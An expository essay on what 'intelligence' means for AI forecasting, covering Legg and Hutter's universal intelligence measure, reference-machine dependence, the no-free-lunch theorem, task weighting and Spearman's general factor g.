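# Intelligence as General Capability: One Ability, or a Word for Being Good at Things?

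## What it means to call a system intelligent

People who write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often treat intelligence as a quantity and reason from how much of it a system has to what the system will be able to do. A typical claim is that a more intelligent system would also be better at persuasion, chemistry and strategy. But these are very different kinds of work. A persuader needs a feel for the listener, a chemist needs thousands of facts about substances and some way of running experiments, and a strategist has to guess what an opponent will do next. Why would greater intelligence make a system better at all three?

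It is reasonable to expect a fitter person to be quicker up the stairs and better at carrying the shopping, because both tasks use the same heart, lungs and muscles. There is no similar reason to expect a car with a bigger boot to have better brakes. People who claim that a more intelligent AI system will also be better at other tasks believe their claim is like the one about fitness, but nobody can check that without knowing what "more intelligent" means.

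There is no agreed definition of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reports that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions while developing their own, which they proposed in 2007. *Hive Mind*, a book about IQ, says that in ordinary talk, people who call someone intelligent usually mean that the person has a wide range of mental skills. This usage leaves open where that breadth comes from. Writers on AI use the word in at least four ways, and each requires different support for the claim that a system good at some tasks is also good at others.

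### Four senses of the word

Here, a task is a piece of work with some way of telling success from failure, such as winning a chess game, translating a letter, or finding the mistake in a program. A capability is a task, or a family of similar tasks, that a system can do reliably. General capability is good performance across a wide range of tasks, whatever produces it.

Intelligence can mean average performance over many tasks. Someone chooses the tasks, decides how much each one counts, scores the system on each and averages the scores. For example, if a pupil's average grade has risen since last year, the pupil has improved in at least one subject, but a parent who sees only the average cannot tell whether the chemistry grade rose, stayed the same or fell. In this sense, "more intelligent" summarizes results the system has already achieved, and the summary depends on which tasks were chosen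 and how they were weighted.

Intelligence can also mean a common factor that makes scores on different tasks rise and fall together. The best-known example is the general factor, or g, which Charles Spearman championed in the study of human test scores (New Scientist, 2011). *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) defends the word "intelligence" by comparing it to bodily strength. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than the essayist's grandmother means that he would beat her at free weights, boxing and grip strength. One word can cover all of these because they nearly always go together. If arm strength turned out to have nothing to do with grip strength or winning fights, people could fairly drop the word. In this sense, calling a system intelligent gives some support for expecting it to do well on other tasks, since anyone who knows a few of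 the scores can guess at the rest. But someone must first have observed the correlations in that kind of system.

"Intelligence" can also mean the ability to learn new tasks, measured by how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, attributes this view to the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skill on novel tasks. Suppose two friends start a card game that neither knows, and one plays well by the third hand while the other needs the whole evening. Calling the faster learner more intelligent in this sense implies that she would also be better at chemistry if she studied it. Until then, a slower student who has finished a chemistry course will know more chemistry than she does.

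Finally, the word can mean success at reaching goals in the world. A neighbour who gets the council to mend the road is intelligent in this sense. She knows whom to ring, waits until the month before the election, and turns up with a petition. Nobody set her a test, and her success depends on time, a telephone and other people's cooperation as well as her own thinking. Legg and Hutter define intelligence this way in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, writing that it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts and an environment is whatever it acts in. *On the universal definition of intelligence* counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus.

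The two senses partly overlap. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns its definition into a formula that adds up an agent's success over all the environments the formula covers, giving simpler ones more weight, so reaching goals becomes a kind of average performance. The senses still differ in practice, because a high score on an examiner's tasks does not guarantee success where other people resist and money runs out.

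### Narrow systems, general systems and superintelligence

A narrow system performs a fixed set of tasks in one domain, perhaps extremely well. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the chess computer Deep Blue as a prime example. It outplayed people at chess but could not apply that ability to anything else. They say the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with a chessboard in plain view of its camera.

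A general system can perform a wide variety of tasks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "general-purpose AI" in this sense for both models and systems. Generality comes in degrees, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no sharp break between narrow and general. People are also narrow by some standards, because they cannot sense electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A system's breadth doesn't determine how well it does each task, so "Levels of AGI", a framework from Google DeepMind, separates the two. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that the framework distinguishes depth, which is performance on specific tasks, from breadth across tasks.

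Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a general system at about the human level, though definitions differ in the details. Google DeepMind researchers, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, describe it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they divide into ten components, most of them familiar from the tests psychologists give people.

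Whether a system counts as intelligent can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones tested a strong claim, that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definitions. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on a psychological test profile or on learning efficiency, and the result was unclear under economic definitions because there was too little data on whether AI replaces workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a finding, and Aguilera Briones presents it that way.

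A system beyond AGI would be called a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in his 2014 book of that name for an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition covers persuasion, chemistry and strategy, so a superintelligence that is good at one of them is by definition also good at the others. It is an open question whether improving today's systems would produce one.

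### Three cases

The differences between the senses are clearer in hard comparisons than in easy ones. Hardly anyone needs to ask in which sense Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, another example from *We're Not Platonists*.

The first of three examples is a chess engine like Deep Blue, which runs a fixed program. The second is a woman who has read widely all her life, writes well and knows a good deal of history, law and medicine, but needs months to get used to new software. Psychologists would say that she has plenty of crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) and less fluid intelligence (flexible reasoning about unfamiliar problems). Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone can weigh these two kinds of intelligence against each other without being arbitrary. The third example is a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce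 text of its own. I use OpenAI's GPT-5 because Hendrycks and colleagues published a full set of scores for it in October 2025. Newer models may well have a different profile.

When we rank by average performance, the order depends on which tasks we list. If the list holds written exam questions from many subjects, the language model probably comes first. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 nine points out of ten for general knowledge and full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. The well-read woman comes next, and the engine comes last because it cannot read the questions. But their complete list also includes vision, hearing, speed and long-term memory, all with equal weight, and on that list GPT-5 reached 57 percent. If the woman earned full marks on eight of the ten components and half marks on the two that suit her least, memory storage and on-the-spot reasoning, she would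 score 90 percent. She would then rank above the model, although the abilities of both are the same as before.

The common factor does not rank the three. To find such a factor, researchers give many test-takers the same tests and see which scores rise and fall together. They have such data for people, so the woman can be ranked among people, perhaps near the middle, since questions about knowledge would raise her score and unfamiliar puzzles would lower it. The engine cannot take the tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that current language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but they conclude very little from this. They argue that success on such puzzles at best goes with some broader ability in humans, and that a machine's high score does not show that the machine has that ability too.

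The woman ranks first at learning if the test runs long enough, even though she is slow. She masters the new software by spring and can still use it in autumn. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to retain new information. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the system must take in the same context again at every interaction. Within a single session, GPT-5 might still learn the rules of a new game faster than she does, while the engine learns nothing over any period.

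In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) describes a starker case, a language model whose parameters (the internal numbers set by training) are frozen and whose computation is fully deterministic. According to Ng, this model will keep giving correct answers in its domain but cannot learn. Ng still calls it intelligent in that domain, because Ng's definition concerns what a system can produce and treats the speed of learning as a separate matter. Anyone who follows Chollet would have to disagree, even if they agreed with Ng about what the model does.

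How well a system reaches goals depends on its setting. In an ordinary town, the woman can sign a lease, open a bank account and persuade a neighbour. A language model in a chat window can do such things only through the people who read its text. With a browser, an e-mail account and a means of payment, the same model can reach more goals, even though its parameters haven't changed. The engine ranks last in the town but first at a chess tournament. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against reading too much into this kind of mismatch between a system and its setting. A language model on a server in the desert without power fails at everything, but nearly any human plan would also fail in the deep sea.

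### Why forecasts depend on the answer

According to the shorthand critique, "intelligence" is only short for "being good at things". Saying that a system succeeds at chemistry because it is intelligent then means that it succeeds because it is good at things, including chemistry. The pseudonymous writer XiXiDu complains in *The Futility of Intelligence* that nobody can make a new prediction from this kind of explanation. A forecaster who expects a system to get better at persuasion because it got better at mathematics would need separate evidence about persuasion, since calling the system intelligent provides none.

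Forecasts about AI often use abilities that have been measured to predict ones that haven't. Mathematics scores are easy to get, but a government may care much more about whether a system can manipulate voters or help to make a weapon, which is harder to test. A jump in the mathematics score is a warning about these other abilities if a common factor links them all in machines, but it may not be if "more intelligent" only means a higher average.

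The wording of a forecast can also shift its date by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the same surveys, the even-odds date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, though a casual reader could take the two milestones for the same thing. The respondents answered before the models of 2026 existed and might give other dates now.

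The meaning of "intelligent" matters most in the argument for an intelligence explosion, a feedback process in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, made the argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and so on. Good's definition guarantees that his machine is skilled at design. If a real system does well on most tests, its skill at designing AI still has to be shown separately.

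The argument may not need a single scale of intelligence. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critic of Bostrom's book, agrees with Bostrom that one could replace the scale with an ability profile, which scores each ability separately. A forecaster who does so has to say which ability drives the feedback. The reply considers programming as a candidate, and whether a system that gets better at programming in general also gets better at improving its own program.

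## Intelligence as average performance over all tasks

When intelligence means average performance, the weight given to each task can determine which of two systems is more intelligent. Suppose system A scores 90 out of 100 at chemistry, 90 at strategy and 10 at persuasion, while system B scores 60 at all three. With equal weights, A averages 63.3 and B averages 60, so A is more intelligent in this sense. If persuasion counts for half and the other two tasks for a quarter each, A's average falls to 50 while B's stays at 60, so B is more intelligent.

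The two systems tie when persuasion has a weight of 0.375 and the other tasks share the rest equally. An examiner can exceed that weight without thinking about weights. Suppose she splits persuasion into persuading by letter and persuading face to face, and each system scores the same on both as it did on the original task. Persuasion then makes up half of a plain average of the four scores, which gives A 50 and B 60. Choosing the list of tasks is therefore a way of choosing the weights, and the indices that average AI systems' benchmark scores depend on the same choice.

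The weights can change which system ranks higher only when each system is better than the other at some task. If B had scored 95 on every task, it would lead A under any weights.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence in a way that didn't depend on an examiner's choice of tasks. Their definition averages performance over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, with weights set by a mathematical rule.

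### Legg and Hutter's formula, term by term

In *Universal Intelligence*, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ.

The agent and the environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The reward defines the goal, so setting a task only requires specifying when the environment rewards the agent. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

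V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Which agent has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. If one agent receives 0.9 every round, and another receives 0.2 per round while it experiments for 80 rounds and 1.0 per round after that, the first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second catches up at round 640 and leads from then on. To avoid picking a cut-off, Legg and Hutter admit only environments where the total reward is at most 1, however long the interaction lasts. Each environment's rule for assigning rewards then determines how much early rewards count relative to late ones.

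An environment is computable if some program could calculate how it responds, including the odds of any random events. There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight, because even a tiny weight given to each would add up to infinity.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity because there is almost never a much shorter program that prints it.

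The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment μ. An environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter justify this rule by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that expect simple patterns will do better on average.

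A more intelligent agent will not do better every time. In one example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Whoever answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, but this time the man pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Averaging over many environments is meant to keep such luck from counting as intelligence.

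*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the effort to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. Without that justification, the sum over all environments still makes sense, but there is no longer a reason to prefer these weights to others.

### What the measure gets right

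The formula ranks agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores very low, because it does well only at chess, a fairly complex environment with a small weight. A basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded beats both. A version that remembers its last two moves does better, because it can succeed at a game that rewards only alternating between up and down. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, scores highest. It takes every computable environment into account and always picks the action with the highest expected reward, but no computer can run it exactly.

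An agent's Υ score doesn't depend on how people or other machines perform. An IQ score, by contrast, gives a person's position within a group. Legg and Hutter argue that such a scale would suit machines badly, because some machines outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the whole field keeps changing. They also wonder whether a human would score very high on Υ, given how much of the brain is specialized for human senses.

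The definition also does not depend on how an agent produces its behavior. Legg and Hutter say they would count an absurdly large table of stored answers as intelligent if it worked in enough environments. So a high score is no evidence of one underlying ability, because many unrelated tricks can earn the same score as a single clever method.

A high average guarantees a high score on a particular task only if that task carries enough weight. If no score can exceed 100, an average of 99 guarantees at least 98 on a task with half the weight, but it allows a score of zero on a task with one percent of the weight. Any program that describes a sceptical voter is likely to be long, so persuading that voter would count for very little in Υ, and an agent could fail at it while keeping nearly all of its score. Legg and Hutter claim only that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple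 environments and reasonably well in many complex ones.

Knowledge of one environment can matter more than a high average across all environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of Earth. Google's driving system would take its passengers home safely, even though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

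Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is only asymptotically computable, meaning a calculation can approach the true value without ever finishing. A practical test would have to sample environments and replace K with something computable.

One precedent is the C-Test, developed by the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo, in which people or programs continue sequences of letters. The sequence "a, d, g, j" (the next letter is m) has a complexity of 9, and harder sequences go up to about 14. Legg and Hutter describe it as the only formal definition they knew of that had led to a usable test. Their main complaint is that the test-taker only watches a pattern and never has to act on anything.

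### The choice of reference machine

K measures the length of a program, and a program has to be written for some machine, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. It can be any universal computer, meaning one that can imitate every other computer when given a suitable translation program. A pattern that takes ten bits to describe on one machine might take thirty on another.

For many purposes the choice of reference machine hardly matters. Switching machines adds at most the length of the translation program to K, and that length is the same for every pattern. If the pattern is a million bits long, an extra twenty bits make no difference. But in the intelligence formula K is in the exponent, so twenty bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in *Universal Intelligence* that changing the reference machine can reverse the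 ranking of two agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, and they admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to single out the right machine.

Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. It used a slightly different version of the measure, with a somewhat larger class of environments and explicit discounting of later rewards. Scores lie between 0 and 1. The paper allowed any weights that some universal machine could produce, so every environment has at least a little weight.

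In their simplest construction, one environment has two possible first actions. One leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, and the other leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. This environment has a weight of 0.999, and all the others share the remaining 0.001. An agent therefore scores above 0.999 if it happens to start with the right action and below 0.001 if it doesn't, regardless of how well it does in the other environments.

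The same trick works against AIXI, which gets the highest possible score when the measure uses the weights AIXI was built for. Leike and Hutter choose weights that favor environments where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever. They prove that for any version of AIXI and any ε > 0, there are weights under which that AIXI scores at most ε while the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.

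Leike and Hutter also prove the reverse case, where the measure stays fixed and AIXI is built with bad weights. Suppose AIXI starts out almost certain that any departure from some fixed policy leads to hell. If it expects even a modest reward from following the policy, it will never depart from it, and so will never learn that its belief was false. They call such weights a dogmatic prior. If the policy is poor enough, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

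A third result is that for any policy a computer can carry out, some choice of weights puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that does nothing.

Their last result is that, across the whole class of computable environments, no agent leads another under every choice of weights, as B did when it scored 95 at everything. Wherever two agents behave differently, there is an environment that rewards the first forever for what it does at that point and punishes the second. So no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere, and agents can't be ranked without weights.

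Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective". But they proved only that bad reference machines exist, and they call the ones they construct unnatural. Every machine a sensible person would choose might still rank two given agents in the same order. Legg and Hutter reported that the order of their simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

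"Natural" is hard to define. Leike and Hutter discuss the proposal that a good machine should need only a short program to imitate some standard machine. For the dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.001, ten bits are enough, so this requirement alone would not exclude it. One can also require that the standard machine need only a short program to imitate the proposed machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine. An earlier attempt to settle the matter mathematically, based on how easily machines imitate one another, failed because its equation has no solution. In practice, a test designer can reduce how much the results depend on the choice of machine. The C-Test does this by using only questions where one answer is much simpler than its rivals, so that the same answer would be simplest on most machines.

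### The no free lunch theorem

Weights are hard to justify, and treating all problems equally, which is possible when there are finitely many, doesn't show which search algorithms are better. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search algorithms "perform equally well when their performance is averaged against all possible objective functions", as *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) puts it. An objective function assigns a value to each point the algorithm might look at, and the algorithm tries to find a point with a good value. The theorem applies to algorithms that never look at the same point twice.

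The smallest case has two boxes, each of which either holds a prize (1) or is empty (0). There are four possible arrangements.

| Left box | Right box | Left first: prize at first look? | Right first: prize at first look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

Opening either box first finds a prize at once in two of the four arrangements, and tossing a coin to choose doesn't improve on that. By the second look, both orders have found a prize in three of the four, which proves the theorem for two boxes.

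Suppose there are two boxes, each of which may or may not hold a prize, and someone opens the left one. Whether it holds a prize or not, two arrangements are still possible, and the right box holds a prize in exactly one of them. With a hundred boxes, each unopened box likewise holds a prize in exactly half of the arrangements that fit what the searcher has seen so far. The searcher therefore never has a reason to prefer one unopened box to another, so a clever searcher has no advantage over a foolish one.

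In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they don't weight all environments equally. The reply is correct, and it applies to much more than their formula. Suppose the world has one regularity, that the left box never holds a prize unless the right box does too. Then either both boxes hold a prize, only the right one does, or neither does. If these three arrangements are equally likely, opening the right box first finds a prize immediately in two of them, while opening the left box first does so in only one.

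Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all algorithms tie over a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values of any problem in the set among its points gives a problem that is also in the set. The three arrangements above fail this condition, because swapping the boxes in "left empty, right full" gives the arrangement that the regularity excludes.

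The share of sets that are closed under permutation shrinks as the number of boxes grows. With two boxes, 7 of the 15 possible non-empty sets of arrangements are closed; with three boxes, 15 of 255 are. Igel and Toussaint report that such sets make up a negligible share of all possible sets and that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to form one. They also extend the theorem to unequal weights, where a tie can still occur, but only under special conditions. For problems defined on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds that the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases.

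The theorem therefore does not rule out a system that is good at chemistry, strategy, persuasion and many other things. Those tasks all belong to the same world, where objects keep their shape, causes come before effects, and yesterday's prices are a fair guide to today's. A system that exploits these regularities can outperform one that doesn't on almost every task people care about.

The theorem does rule out a method that is better on average whatever the world is like. People who cite it against general intelligence, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun does, are right that any successful learner or searcher depends on assumptions about its problems. But the theorem does not settle how wide a range of problems one set of assumptions can cover. Forecasters need to know, for example, whether the regularities that help a system with chemistry also help it with persuasion.

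### Can a list of tasks ever be complete?

Blair Fix argues in *Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist* (Economics from the Top Down) that no complete measure of general performance is possible. He defines intelligence as computation and imagines asking a software engineer for a program that "generally computes". The engineer would ask what it was supposed to compute, because real programs solve particular problems, and there is no end to the problems one could invent. Fix compares measuring general intelligence to writing the longest possible sentence. Someone can always add "and then" to the sentence, just as someone can always name a task that the measure left out.

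Fix's argument works against any finite test, but an endless list can still have a definite total, just as the endless series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. Legg and Hutter's sum already includes every computable environment, so inventing another one can't refute it. The sum's weak point is its weights, and Fix's objection is strongest as an objection to them.

Fix's second argument is about how much people differ. A program that examined about 16,000 positions a second beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus at chess in 1967, while Deep Blue needed about 200 million a second to beat Garry Kasparov thirty years later. If search speed measures chess ability, Kasparov was some 10,000 times better than Dreyfus. Fix doubts that he was 10,000 times more intelligent, since nobody is the best at everything and Kasparov's lead would shrink with every task added to the test.

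To show this, Fix simulated 10,000 people on up to 10,000 tasks and measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone scores the same and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. On a single task the index was about 0.38. As he added tasks with unrelated scores, the index for the average score soon fell far below 0.11, his estimate for the SAT, the American college entrance test. It also fell sharply in a version he considers more realistic, with a correlation of 0.99 between each task and the next. Fix concludes that general intelligence is an artefact of measurement.

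The second version is less realistic than it looks, because only neighbouring tasks have a correlation of 0.99. The correlation falls to roughly 0.37 between tasks a hundred steps apart and below 0.01 at five hundred steps, so most pairs among the 10,000 tasks are practically unrelated. If every pair of tasks instead had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of people's averages would never fall below about 55 percent of its value for a single task, however many tasks Fix added. His result follows from his assumption that distant tasks have almost nothing in common, which would need to be tested with data from people or machines.

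*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, January 2026) takes the dependence on weights further. It defines AGI by requirements that include breadth, learning, transfer between tasks and robustness. Whether an agent meets them depends on the family of tasks, the distribution over those tasks, the scoring method and the limits on time and computing power. The distribution gives the probability that the agent will face each task, so it serves as the weights.

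Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks but not under another. In the proof he puts all the weight on a task the agent does well and then all of it on one it does badly, which is an extreme version of the example of A and B. He also proves that an agent's lowest average over all possible weightings of a finite list of tasks equals its score on its worst task, which is 10 for A and 60 for B. Requiring competence under every weighting therefore means requiring competence on every task.

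Some of the paper's stronger claims go beyond its proofs. Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI, but his proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a system may fail on 5 percent of tasks and so far fails on none, moving 1 percent of the weight to a task it cannot do leaves it well within the limit. Only a system already at the limit could stop qualifying after a tiny change. The last step of another theorem, on robustness, is valid only if the definition allows no failures.

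Majumdar also calls AGI timelines "category errors", because a date for AGI means nothing until someone specifies the tasks. That is a fair complaint about many forecasts, but a forecaster can answer it by naming the tasks and the pass mark. Majumdar accepts that claims tied to a stated distribution of tasks are meaningful.

### Is a rough, agreed list enough?

One could answer that none of this matters much in practice. Statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods that somebody had to choose, and few people conclude that inflation doesn't exist. If most experts could agree on a reasonable list of tasks and rough weights, perhaps "intelligence" need only mean the weighted average of performance on those tasks.

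This reply is often good enough for comparing systems, because people only have to agree on the weights as precisely as the comparison requires. If everyone accepts that persuasion should count for between 20 and 35 percent, with the rest split equally, A beats B on every acceptable weighting, because they tie at 37.5 percent. If opinions range from 30 to 50 percent, the experts can say which weights favour which system, but they should not announce a winner. The comparison between the well-read woman and GPT-5 was such a case, since their order reversed between two reasonable lists.

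The reply is weaker as a definition. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter compare intelligence with randomness, which statisticians check by running a sequence of numbers through a set of tests. If "random" meant passing those tests, someone could build a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. A fixed list of tasks has the same problem, because a developer who knows the list can write a special routine for each item. Legg and Hutter describe a program with separate algorithms for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies, which could earn a respectable IQ score but be nearly useless for anything else. Examiners can safely assume that a human test-taker doesn't work that way.

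Lists also go out of date. Legg and Hutter mention memory and arithmetic, which people once considered hallmarks of intelligence but which are trivial for a machine. An examiner who drops such tasks because machines do them easily changes the weights, so scores from before and after no longer measure the same thing.

The reply is weakest for abilities that an agreed list of tasks leaves out, which might include persuasion. A higher average is evidence of better persuasion only if systems that do well on the listed tasks also tend to persuade well. To find that out, someone has to test persuasion in many systems and compare the scores with their averages.

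## The common factor in human test scores

Psychologists have been comparing people's scores on different tests for more than a century. In 1904, Spearman published results from several small groups, including 33 boys at an English preparatory school. He ranked the boys in four school subjects by their examination results, corrected for age. He also measured the smallest difference in pitch each boy could reliably hear and obtained a ranking of musical talent for those who took music lessons.

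Spearman then calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, which measures how closely they agree. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings put the boys in the same order, and 0 means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
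| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Boys who were good at Latin and Greek tended to be good at mathematics and to hear finer differences between two notes. This pattern of positive correlations is called the positive manifold. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, researchers have found it across test batteries (sets of tests given together), populations and cultures.

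Spearman also noticed that the correlations get smaller, with few exceptions, towards the right and the bottom of the table. Classics correlates more strongly than English with every other subject, and English more strongly than music. He concluded that the abilities were "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets left open whether there was one common cause or several.

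### Extracting the factor

Suppose each boy's score in a subject is the sum of a general part, which affects all his scores, and a part specific to that subject, and that the specific parts are unrelated to one another. A subject's loading is its correlation with the general factor. The correlation between two subjects is then the product of their loadings. If classics had a loading of 0.9 and music 0.7, they would correlate at 0.63.

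We can also work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. Classics correlates at 0.78 with English and 0.70 with mathematics, and English correlates at 0.64 with mathematics. If we multiply the first two correlations and divide by the third, the loadings of English and mathematics cancel out, leaving the square of the classics loading, 0.853. The classics loading is therefore 0.924. The same method gives 0.844 for English and 0.758 for mathematics.

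Three correlations are not enough to test the idea, because some set of three loadings will usually fit them. Adding music allows a test. Its correlation of 0.63 with classics implies a loading of 0.682, which predicts correlations of 0.58 with English and 0.52 with mathematics. Both actual correlations are 0.51, so the prediction for mathematics is nearly exact and the one for English is somewhat high. A fit to the whole table gives loadings from 0.96 for classics down to 0.65 for music, and their products match all fifteen correlations to within 0.06.

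Variance measures how widely scores are spread, and squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. The factor accounts for 92 percent of the variance in classics, 42 percent in music, and an average of 63 percent across all six measures.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the first principal component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in human test scores. This component is the weighted total of the scores that spreads the test-takers out as much as possible. It usually resembles the general factor but accounts for more of the variance, because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. If three tests all correlate at 0.5, for example, the first principal component accounts for 67 percent of the variance and the common factor for 50 percent. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable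 only if the researchers used the same method.

### Broad and narrow abilities

A single factor couldn't explain all the correlations between test scores. Spearman found that two Latin tests had something in common that they didn't share with two French tests. Later researchers, using larger and more varied sets of tests, found many more correlations that the single factor didn't explain.

Psychologists now usually arrange abilities in a hierarchy. The most widely accepted version, according to Floyd (2013), comes from John Carroll, who analysed more than 460 sets of data. Narrow abilities such as spelling are at the bottom. Narrow abilities that correlate with one another form broad ones, such as verbal ability or memory. The broad abilities also correlate, and g, at the top, accounts for those correlations.

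The blog post *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* describes Carroll's analysis of the 29 tests in the revised Woodcock-Johnson battery. The correlations between the tests were all positive but ranged from 0.05 to 0.73. In Carroll's model, g accounted for 59 percent of the variance that the tests had in common, and nine less general factors of varying breadth accounted for the other 41 percent. Two people with the same g score can therefore have quite different ability profiles.

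### Do different batteries measure the same factor?

If g depended on which tests an examiner chose, it would have the same weakness as an average across tasks. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) checked this in *Just one g* with 436 adults from a study of twins who grew up apart, which also included many of the twins' relatives and spouses.

The participants took 42 tests from three batteries, each developed by a different group of psychologists with its own ideas about the mind. The tests included mental arithmetic, explaining proverbs, rotating shapes, remembering pictures and working out how people in a family tree were related. Johnson and colleagues extracted a separate general factor from each battery, and the estimated correlations between the three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the analysis with five batteries and confirmed the finding.

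These figures are for the estimated factors, after the statistical model has removed whatever is specific to particular tests. Actual total scores agree less closely. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* puts the typical correlation between total scores on two IQ tests at around 0.8.

Johnson and colleagues also warn against treating everything other than g as noise. They estimate that g accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. Some of the rest was consistent across test batteries, so it reflected real differences between people. The tests also varied in how strongly they correlated with g. Working out family relationships had a loading of 0.85, compared with only 0.31 for tracing a path through a grid of dots.

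### Predicting school and work

People with higher g scores tend to stay in education longer, do better at their jobs and be healthier, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls g a strong predictor of all three. About half the variance in intelligence scores is stable from age 11 to about age 80, according to *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

*Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) points out that specific abilities improve some forecasts further. A strong predictor can still leave a lot unexplained. If g correlated at 0.5 with performance in some job, it would account for only a quarter of the variance. An employer with hundreds of applicants could benefit from a test of g, but the test would often be wrong about a particular applicant.

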